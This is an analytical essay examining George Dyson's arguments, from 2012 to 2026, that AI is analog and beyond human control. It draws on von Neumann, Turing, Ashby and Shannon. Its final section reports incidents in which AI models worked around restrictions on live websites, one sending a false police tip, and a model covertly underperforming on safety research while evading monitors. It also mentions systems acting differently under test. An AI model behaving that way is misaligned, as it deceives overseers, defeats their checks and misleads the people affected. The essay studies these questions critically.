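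Matching also need not be analog. The routers compare strings of bits, and strands of DNA pair up letter by letter. Dyson's link between search engines and pulse-frequency coding is even looser. He says both depend on how frequently connections occur between given points. But in von Neumann's account, the rate of pulses in a nerve is itself the signal, while a search engine counts links or clicks and stores the totals as ordinary binary numbers.

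### Digital storage and analog control

In 2005 Dyson placed both genes and brains outside the von Neumann architecture. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) instead said that the genetic system in every living cell is a stored-program computer but that brains are not. In this later view, nature uses digital coding to store, copy and recombine genetic instructions, but relies on analog computing in nervous systems for intelligence and control.

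Dyson acknowledged that there is no precise boundary between digital and analog computing, but illustrated the difference with two ways to find the middle of a road. The digital method is to measure the road's width in some unit and divide by two, which gives an answer to the nearest unit. The analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. His second criterion was that in analog computing "complexity resides in network topology, not in code". A nervous system has no separate program, because its behavior comes from how its cells connect.

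This second criterion allowed Dyson to call large networks of digital machines analog. A vacuum tube works by the overall flow of electrons, whatever path each one takes. Dyson argued that big online systems treat bits the same way, responding to the statistics of a stream rather than to each digit. But treating bits statistically does not make a quantity continuous. A count of clicks is still a whole number, and the computers that process it still follow programs. His claim is therefore about the behavior of the whole network, which could be hard to find in any one machine's code.

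Von Neumann too considered genes digital, but his text gives less support to the second half of Dyson's division, that control in nature is analog. In his August talk *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) said that "all control systems in nature are analog" and that von Neumann "very clearly said" the brain computes by relative frequency, with no digital code. In von Neumann's account, however, the digital nerve pulse controls the contraction of a muscle. He also distinguished two kinds of message in the nervous system, numbers and logical orders, and his remarks about frequency concern the numbers. To explain orders, he gave nerve pulses as his example and called the nervous system "a digital logical system".

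### Von Neumann's patent

In the same talk Dyson said that von Neumann had only one patent, that nobody reads it, and that it describes a "neuromorphic", or brain-like, computer that can do anything. Von Neumann filed the patent *Non-linear capacitance or inductance switching, amplifying, and memory organs* in April 1954 and assigned it to IBM. In it he proposed a replacement for the vacuum tube in "logical machines". He preferred to make it from a crystal diode, which he expected to be up to 1,000 times faster than a tube.

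The device is a circuit element with a natural frequency of oscillation. A power supply drives it with a wave at about twice that frequency. Once the wave is strong enough, the element starts to oscillate at half the wave's frequency. Each of its cycles spans two cycles of the wave, so it can start on either of the two, and nothing in the wave favors one over the other. The two possible oscillations are half a cycle apart, and one represents 0 and the other 1.

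A weak signal that arrives just as the power passes the threshold determines which oscillation starts. Later signals of that strength have no effect, so the element keeps its value while the power stays on. The signal need not be exact, because the element settles into whichever oscillation is closer to it. When three elements feed into a fourth, the fourth takes the value of the majority. Fixing one of the three inputs at 1 makes the output the "or" of the other two, and fixing it at 0 makes it the "and".

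*A New Concept in Computing*, a US National Security Agency paper explaining the patent, says the scheme represents digital information by the phase of a radio signal. It shows that majority votes and negation are enough to build any logical function, and combines them into one stage of an adder. Dyson is right in that sense that the invention can do anything, but so can any other complete set of logic parts. The patent covers components, which an engineer could use in a conventional computer.

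Like the invention, a neuron that fires when at least two of its three inputs are active takes a majority vote. *Spin Wave Neuroanalog of von Neumann’s Microwave Computer* (2014) compares the invention with neural tissue, though it too describes the invention as a way to do binary arithmetic with oscillators. "Brain-like" is thus a possible later interpretation, but the patent itself describes a digital device. The word "only" may also be wrong, because the patent's record lists a related US patent, number 3,000,564.

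### The exchange of 2019

In von Neumann's device, a continuous wave carries a digital value because the circuit settles into one of two states and ignores small differences. The scientists who heard Dyson's talk raised the same point against his distinction between continuous and discrete systems. Dyson had argued that even the smallest analog system has "the full power of the continuum", because any piece of a line contains infinitely many points, just as the whole line does. When the computer designer Danny Hillis wondered whether he was making too much of the difference, Dyson replied that he was "definitely making too much of it".

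Hillis's reason was that noise makes every real signal fluctuate, so values that are very close together cannot be told apart. Analog systems usually deal with this by filtering out some frequencies, and digital systems by disallowing some amplitudes. Hillis considered the choice "just an engineering trick". Half a line has as many points as the whole line, but he said that cutting an analog signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal.

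The physicist Seth Lloyd said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the question in the 1940s by showing that continuous systems with noise and limited power and bandwidth are "effectively digital". In Shannon's standard case, a channel of bandwidth *B*, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, can reliably carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second. With a bandwidth of 1,000 cycles per second and a signal 15 times as powerful as the noise, the limit is 4,000 bits per second. The signal can take infinitely many values, but a receiver can distinguish only a finite number of messages. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld added that reducing the fluctuations in an analog signal takes proportionately more power, so unlimited precision would be unaffordable.

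These replies refute Dyson's argument from the continuum, because no physical system can use infinitely fine differences. They leave open how brains compute, since Shannon's formula measures how much information a signal can carry, not what a network does with it. The psychologist Tom Griffiths described an experiment that supports another part of Dyson's view, that nature copies information digitally. In it, Simon Kirby and his colleagues had people copy slide whistle sounds, passing them from one person to the next. A slide whistle can play any pitch, but the sounds quickly turned into sequences of distinct, repeated elements.

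Hillis also said that people use "analog" in two unrelated senses. It can mean continuous, or it can mean that a computation has the same structure as the thing it is about, as a map does. A map can be analog in the second sense even when it is stored on a digital computer. He treated whether a machine's procedure is separate from its structure or built into it as another issue.

Dyson said he had not got to his other point, that nature builds very intelligent systems without digital programming. This is his stronger claim, and the objections about noise don't affect it. But it concerns where a system's behavior comes from, so it doesn't require continuous quantities, and "analog" is a misleading name for it.

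### Neural networks on digital chips

Artificial neural networks show how much these meanings can differ. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules by which it recognizes a face or continues a sentence. Training produces those rules by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Networks therefore come close to what Dyson calls analog computing, although their designers usually fix the pattern of connections in advance and training changes only the strengths.

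The leading models of 2026 are digital in the ordinary sense, because they run on digital processors, which hold the weights as strings of bits at exact addresses. Kurzweil argued that a digital machine can still imitate a brain, because it can reproduce analog values as precisely as needed and the brain's own precision is low. Engineers often run trained networks with 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 values. That is a precision of between two and three decimal digits, the same range von Neumann estimated for neurons.

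Von Neumann's idea of a short code fits a digital processor following instructions that make it behave like a network. He suspected that the brain works the other way around, with exact mathematics running on top of a statistical system.

Dyson acknowledged in 2019 that most neural networks were simulations on digital computers. He expected this to change as drones, self-driving cars and phones created demand for neuromorphic chips, which build the network directly into the hardware. By 2026 these chips had not replaced digital processors in the leading models. Some of them are themselves digital, such as Intel's Loihi 2, which uses digital circuits to pass pulses between artificial neurons. There is still a case for analog hardware. Hillis agreed with Freeman Dyson that engineers had pushed digital methods too far, using a great deal of power. Gershenfeld's rule implies that analog circuits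 should have the best chance where low precision is enough, as it often is in neural networks.

Current networks also do not fit Dyson's division between digital storage and analog control. The weights that determine a network's behavior are a digital file that can be copied exactly, as a cell copies its genes. Dyson told the group that an analog control system has no program in which "you can change a bit here and get a different outcome". Anyone who has a trained network's file can do that, although the outcome is hard to predict.

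## Dyson's argument that AI is outside human control, 2012 to 2026

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, warned in 1949 about control systems that people could not control. Programmers supervised the computers of the time directly, which made the warning easy to dismiss. Dyson thinks it applies now. He never set out his reasons as a single argument, but his interviews and talks of 2012 and his essays of 2019 contain these steps:

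1. There is no systematic way to tell what a program will do by reading it. (Turing's logic)
2. Code copies itself, and machines now give instructions to other machines faster than people can follow. (Self-replicating code)
3. Large computer networks now work like nervous systems, with no program in charge of the whole. (Brain comparison)
4. A controller has to be as complex as whatever it controls. (Ashby's cybernetics)
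5. A complex system has no description simpler than itself. (Brain comparison)
6. Anything complicated enough to be intelligent is too complicated to understand. (Brain comparison)
7. People can build things they do not understand. (Brain comparison)

Dyson concludes that no supervision by programmers can guarantee how AI will behave, and that machines will come to control the people who built them. His conclusion depends mostly on the comparison with brains and barely on self-replicating code, which only the second step of his argument needs.

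### What Turing ruled out

Dyson bases the first step of his argument on Turing's 1936 paper. "You can't predict how software will behave by inspecting it," he told Kelly in 2012, adding that the only way to find out is to run it. In *Turing's Cathedral*, he is more careful and says only that there is no "systematic way" to predict this by inspection.

The usual modern proof starts by assuming a checker that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A programmer could then write a new program that takes another program's code, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the checker cannot exist. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

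The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, and running a program doesn't always show whether it will stop, since one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. But people can prove things about particular programs. Anyone who reads the Princeton program that added up a hundred numbers can see that it stops after a hundred passes. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system, meets its specification, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly. An operator could refuse to run any program that comes without such a proof.

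In 2012 Dyson found Turing's result reassuring. He told Kelly that because some code will always be unpredictable, no government or company could establish a complete "digital dictatorship". By 2019 he was presenting machines beyond their programmers' control as a danger. Turing's result proves neither claim, because a ruler who owns the computers can switch them off without predicting what every possible program would do.

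Dyson gave the flash crash of May 6, 2010 as an example of machines acting too fast for people to follow. US share prices plunged and recovered that afternoon, and he said most people still didn't know what had happened. US regulators had reconstructed much of it by September 2010. They described one fund's automated order to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which high-speed traders then bought and resold among themselves. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The software reacted faster than any person could have, but it was following a rule that people had written.

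### Ashby's law and von Neumann's conjecture

In *The Third Law*, Dyson presents three "laws of artificial intelligence". The first, which he credits to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. If that is true, people could not control a machine more complex than themselves.

Ashby's own principle, requisite variety, is narrower. He imagined a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell shows the outcome. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The controller then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below four (12 ÷ 3). To get the same outcome every time, it would need 12 responses.

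The calculation counts only the disturbances that affect the outcome someone cares about. A room holds an enormous number of moving molecules, but a thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off keeps it warm enough. One response can also deal with many disturbances. Disconnecting a computer from the internet stops every email its programs could send, however clever, though it also stops the useful ones. Ashby's principle is hard to satisfy when people want a machine to do many things online and avoid only the harmful ones, and Dyson's version of the principle is strongest in that situation.

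Taken literally, Dyson's version would also mean that a machine could not control human society unless it was as complex as that society.

The second law, which Dyson attributes to von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest behavioral description, so trying to formalize its behavior makes things more complicated. Von Neumann raised the idea in his 1948 lecture while discussing how people recognize shapes. Defining a triangle is easy, but defining everything that people see as triangular, including crooked and half-drawn figures, is much harder. He thought the simplest definition of such a resemblance might be the wiring of the visual brain.

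Von Neumann made a bolder claim in Illinois the following year. He said that simple objects are easier to describe than to build, but that in the complicated parts of formal logic it is much harder to say what an object can do than to produce it. His editor, Burks, later asked the logician Kurt Gödel which theorem von Neumann might have meant. Gödel suggested the universal Turing machine, whose complete behavior has no finite description because no procedure can predict it. Gödel called the extension of this idea to finite mechanisms "von Neumann's conjecture".

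Dyson therefore turned a conjecture into a law. He is right that von Neumann meant behavior, since von Neumann's universal constructor has an adequate description of its structure on its tape. But controlling something seldom requires a complete description of its behavior. A bridge engineer needs to know how much weight will break the bridge but doesn't need to know how every atom in it will move.

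### The third law and its loophole

The third law is Dyson's own. He writes that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. The physicist Emerson Pugh had made a similar point about brains, in a remark that his son published in 1977. He said that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

Dyson offers no proof. One possible argument comes from von Neumann's grid machines. Such a machine cannot hold a square-by-square plan of itself inside its own outline, and a brain might likewise be unable to hold a complete model of itself. But understanding something does not require a complete model of it. Engineers understand processors without keeping every transistor in mind, and teams with written records and computers can understand more than any one person can.

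Whether the law holds also depends on what counts as intelligence and understanding. A programmer can explain in a few pages how a traditional chess program searches through moves, and the program can still beat its author. If that is intelligent behavior, the law is false; otherwise, defending the law requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't simply exclude whatever people understand. Trained neural networks fit the law better, because engineers understand the training procedure but can explain only parts of what the finished network does.

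Dyson says that some people take comfort from the law because they assume that nobody can build superhuman intelligence before understanding intelligence. He sees a loophole, because people "don't need to fully understand how a brain works" to build one. This is the strongest step in his argument, since people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and neural networks have since become highly capable without a theory of how they reach their answers. Von Neumann's remark that making an object can be easier than saying what it can do also supports the loophole better than it supports the second law.

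Dyson concludes from the loophole that provably "good" AI is a myth and that trust in true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof." This is reasonable for whole systems, since nobody has a formal definition of good behavior that a proof could use. But narrower proofs exist. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several safety properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and the difficulty of such proofs can grow very quickly with a network's size.

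The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also contributed to the 2019 collection that included Dyson's essay, *Possible Minds*, has argued for "provably beneficial" AI. In one model from his group, a machine that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, because it can learn from the decision what they want. The proof applies to an idealized machine and a reasonably rational person, and nobody has shown that a large trained network has the motives it assumes.

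Dyson's choice between faith and proof also leaves out evidence that falls short of proof. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked, relying on its effects in patients. Tests of AI are less dependable, because a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Dyson went much further in August 2019, proposing that a truly intelligent machine would be intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. He said that he believed such AI already existed and that he did not want proof. Because such a machine would hide its intelligence, no test could count against his belief.

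### Who controls the traffic map?

Dyson's main example of control without a controller is a live traffic map. Drivers get the map in exchange for reporting their speed and location. They use it to avoid jams, which moves the jams and changes the map. There is no control room and, in his words, no "controlling model of the system except the system itself." Because a system is always as complex as itself, this satisfies his first law, which says that a control system must be as complex as the system it controls.

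A simple example shows how the map comes to steer the traffic. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a highway or a side road. The highway takes 20 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it, and the side road takes 30 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars. If everyone takes the highway, the trip lasts 40 minutes. With a live map, drivers switch roads without anyone assigning routes until both trips take 35 minutes, with 750 cars on the highway and 250 on the side road.

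Now suppose that the company adds five minutes to the time it displays for the side road, to keep cars off residential streets. Drivers switch routes until the displayed times are equal, which puts 875 on the highway and 125 on the side road. The highway now actually takes 37.5 minutes and the side road 32.5. The company has moved 125 cars to the highway by changing one number, without giving any driver an order.

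Companies have this kind of power over real maps. Google turned off live traffic data in Ukraine in February 2022, after Russia's invasion. But Google can't choose every driver's route, and outsiders can interfere with its maps. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling a handcart of 99 phones along streets in Berlin. "No one is in control" is true in the sense that nobody plans the whole pattern of traffic, but Google can still change or stop the service.

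Dyson's other examples also have owners. He describes the airline reservation system Sabre as a map of available seats that came to control where airliners flew, through "decentralized intelligence." American Airlines owned Sabre and used it to list its own flights ahead of competitors' until US regulators banned the practice in 1984. Dyson also describes a college social network, evidently modeled on Facebook, as growing from free copies of code "hosted locally." But Facebook ran on its own servers, and in 2018 the company changed its ranking of posts to favor those from friends and family.

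Dyson (2019), in *Childhood's End*, is inconsistent about whether anyone is in control. He writes that "No one is at the controls", and later that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both could be true if the gatekeepers have power over people but don't understand the systems that give it to them. But then part of the danger is corporate power, which laws can limit. Dyson seems to accept this. When the art historian Caroline Jones asked him in August 2019 whether he was recommending faith in the goodness of AI, he said no. He called himself more suspicious than Wiener, whose warning he summarized as "if you hand this over to the corporations, you're in trouble."

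Early readers disagreed in the same way. The journalist Nick Bilton connected the essay to the fortunes of technology founders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. The writer Nicolás Boullosa thought Dyson was proposing analog computing as a remedy for algorithms that act on their own. That is almost the reverse of Dyson's prediction that analog systems would end programmers' control.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor to *Possible Minds*, argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't itself include a desire for power. This is a problem for Dyson's statement that the nature of analog computing "is to assume control". Dyson's reason is that nervous systems learn to control their surroundings as far as they can. But nervous systems evolved in animals that had to survive, and traffic maps did not. A machine trained to pursue goals could still learn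 to seek control as a means to them, so Pinker's distinction does not remove the danger.

### Von Neumann on control

Von Neumann was often optimistic about control. He wanted to use the Princeton computer to forecast the weather and then to influence it. In a letter that Dyson quotes in *Turing's Cathedral*, he wrote that major weather events begin in unstable conditions, which people could control or at least direct with "perfectly practical amounts of energy." Freeman Dyson later argued that von Neumann had overlooked chaos. In a chaotic system a small push can have a large effect, but nobody can calculate far enough ahead what that effect will be. This argument supports George Dyson's view better than Turing's theorem does, because it concerns control of an actual system rather than a method for all possible programs.

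Von Neumann also showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. If three components each give a wrong answer 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. His 1952 lectures dealt with the harder case in which the parts that count the votes can fail too. Dyson's choice between faith and proof leaves out the possibility of proof about a machine whose individual faults nobody can predict. The method is seriously limited for copied software, because three identical copies of a program are likely to make the same mistake, which a majority vote cannot correct.

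By 1955 von Neumann was more worried. In "Can We Survive Technology?", an article for *Fortune*, he argued that technology was outgrowing the planet, because its effects now reached the whole world while countries stayed the same size. He expected people to be able to change the climate deliberately, for example by darkening polar ice to melt it. He rejected bans because useful and dangerous techniques were too closely connected to separate. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought safety could only be relative and would depend on day-to-day judgment and a long series of small, correct decisions.

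Like Dyson, he did not believe a permanent guarantee was possible. But he thought people could still make decisions that mattered, and he worried more about their political institutions than about machines acting outside their instructions.

### Dyson's statements since 2020

In *Analogia: The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control* (2020), Dyson divides the history of people, nature and machines into four epochs. In the fourth, according to a passage Lapham quoted in *The World in Time*, people are "still in the loop but no longer in control."

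Dyson returned to AI in a podcast interview, Nathans & Roncast's *Sorry, Alan* (2023). He said that if Turing were alive he would think people were "nuts" to expect real AI from "defined formal codes", and that it would come from somewhere else. "We haven't at all got there yet," he added, although in 2019 he had said he believed real AI already existed. ChatGPT, by then in wide use, fits neither side of his contrast neatly, because it runs on formal code but got most of its abilities from training.

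In the same interview he recalled the common view that scientists at Los Alamos made a deal with the devil when they built the bomb. He suggested that perhaps the devil wanted the computers, since they have taken over the world and thermonuclear war has not happened. He asked people who work in technology to keep this in mind and "watch out for it", advice that makes sense only if they still have some influence.

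Dyson's more recent discussions of the subject have mostly been about fiction. Sundwall, in *Techs on Texts*, lists a 2024 conversation with him about AI and "alignment (lol)", and one in 2025 about "overlord technologies" in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*. Alignment is the effort to make AI act as people intend. The "lol" is the host's, so it is not evidence of Dyson's view. In May 2026 the two discussed *The Tale of the Big Computer*, a 1966 novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén in which machines quietly take over the organization of society. Sundwall says they also argued for local governance, a human remedy that Dyson does not offer in his 2019 essays.

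### The evidence of 2026

By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that build it, which looks like Dyson's picture of machines instructing machines. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). The lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). People took part in most code changes, but that doesn't show they understood the resulting models.

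Developers can also change a model's abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored only 33 percent, so Moonshot had some control over this ability but did not come close to removing it.

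Other findings support Dyson. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police complained that the incident took two months to detect and report. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could cut off the models' access, but only after it had noticed the problem.

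*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a failure that was harder to see. The company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research into AI capabilities, but about 10 percent when matched tasks were presented as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful behavior, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. This is good evidence for Dyson's loophole, since OpenAI had built a model whose behavior it could measure but not fully explain.

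None of these failures came from evolution by self-replication. The companies trained the models, copied them and decided where to run them, and the unwanted behavior arose in systems the companies were operating. Evolution by self-replication would require a model to copy itself onto other machines, and the copies to vary and pass on the variations that helped them spread. A model that helps write training code for its successor isn't replicating in von Neumann's sense either, because the successor's weights come from another round of training, whereas in his scheme the parent copies its own description into the offspring.
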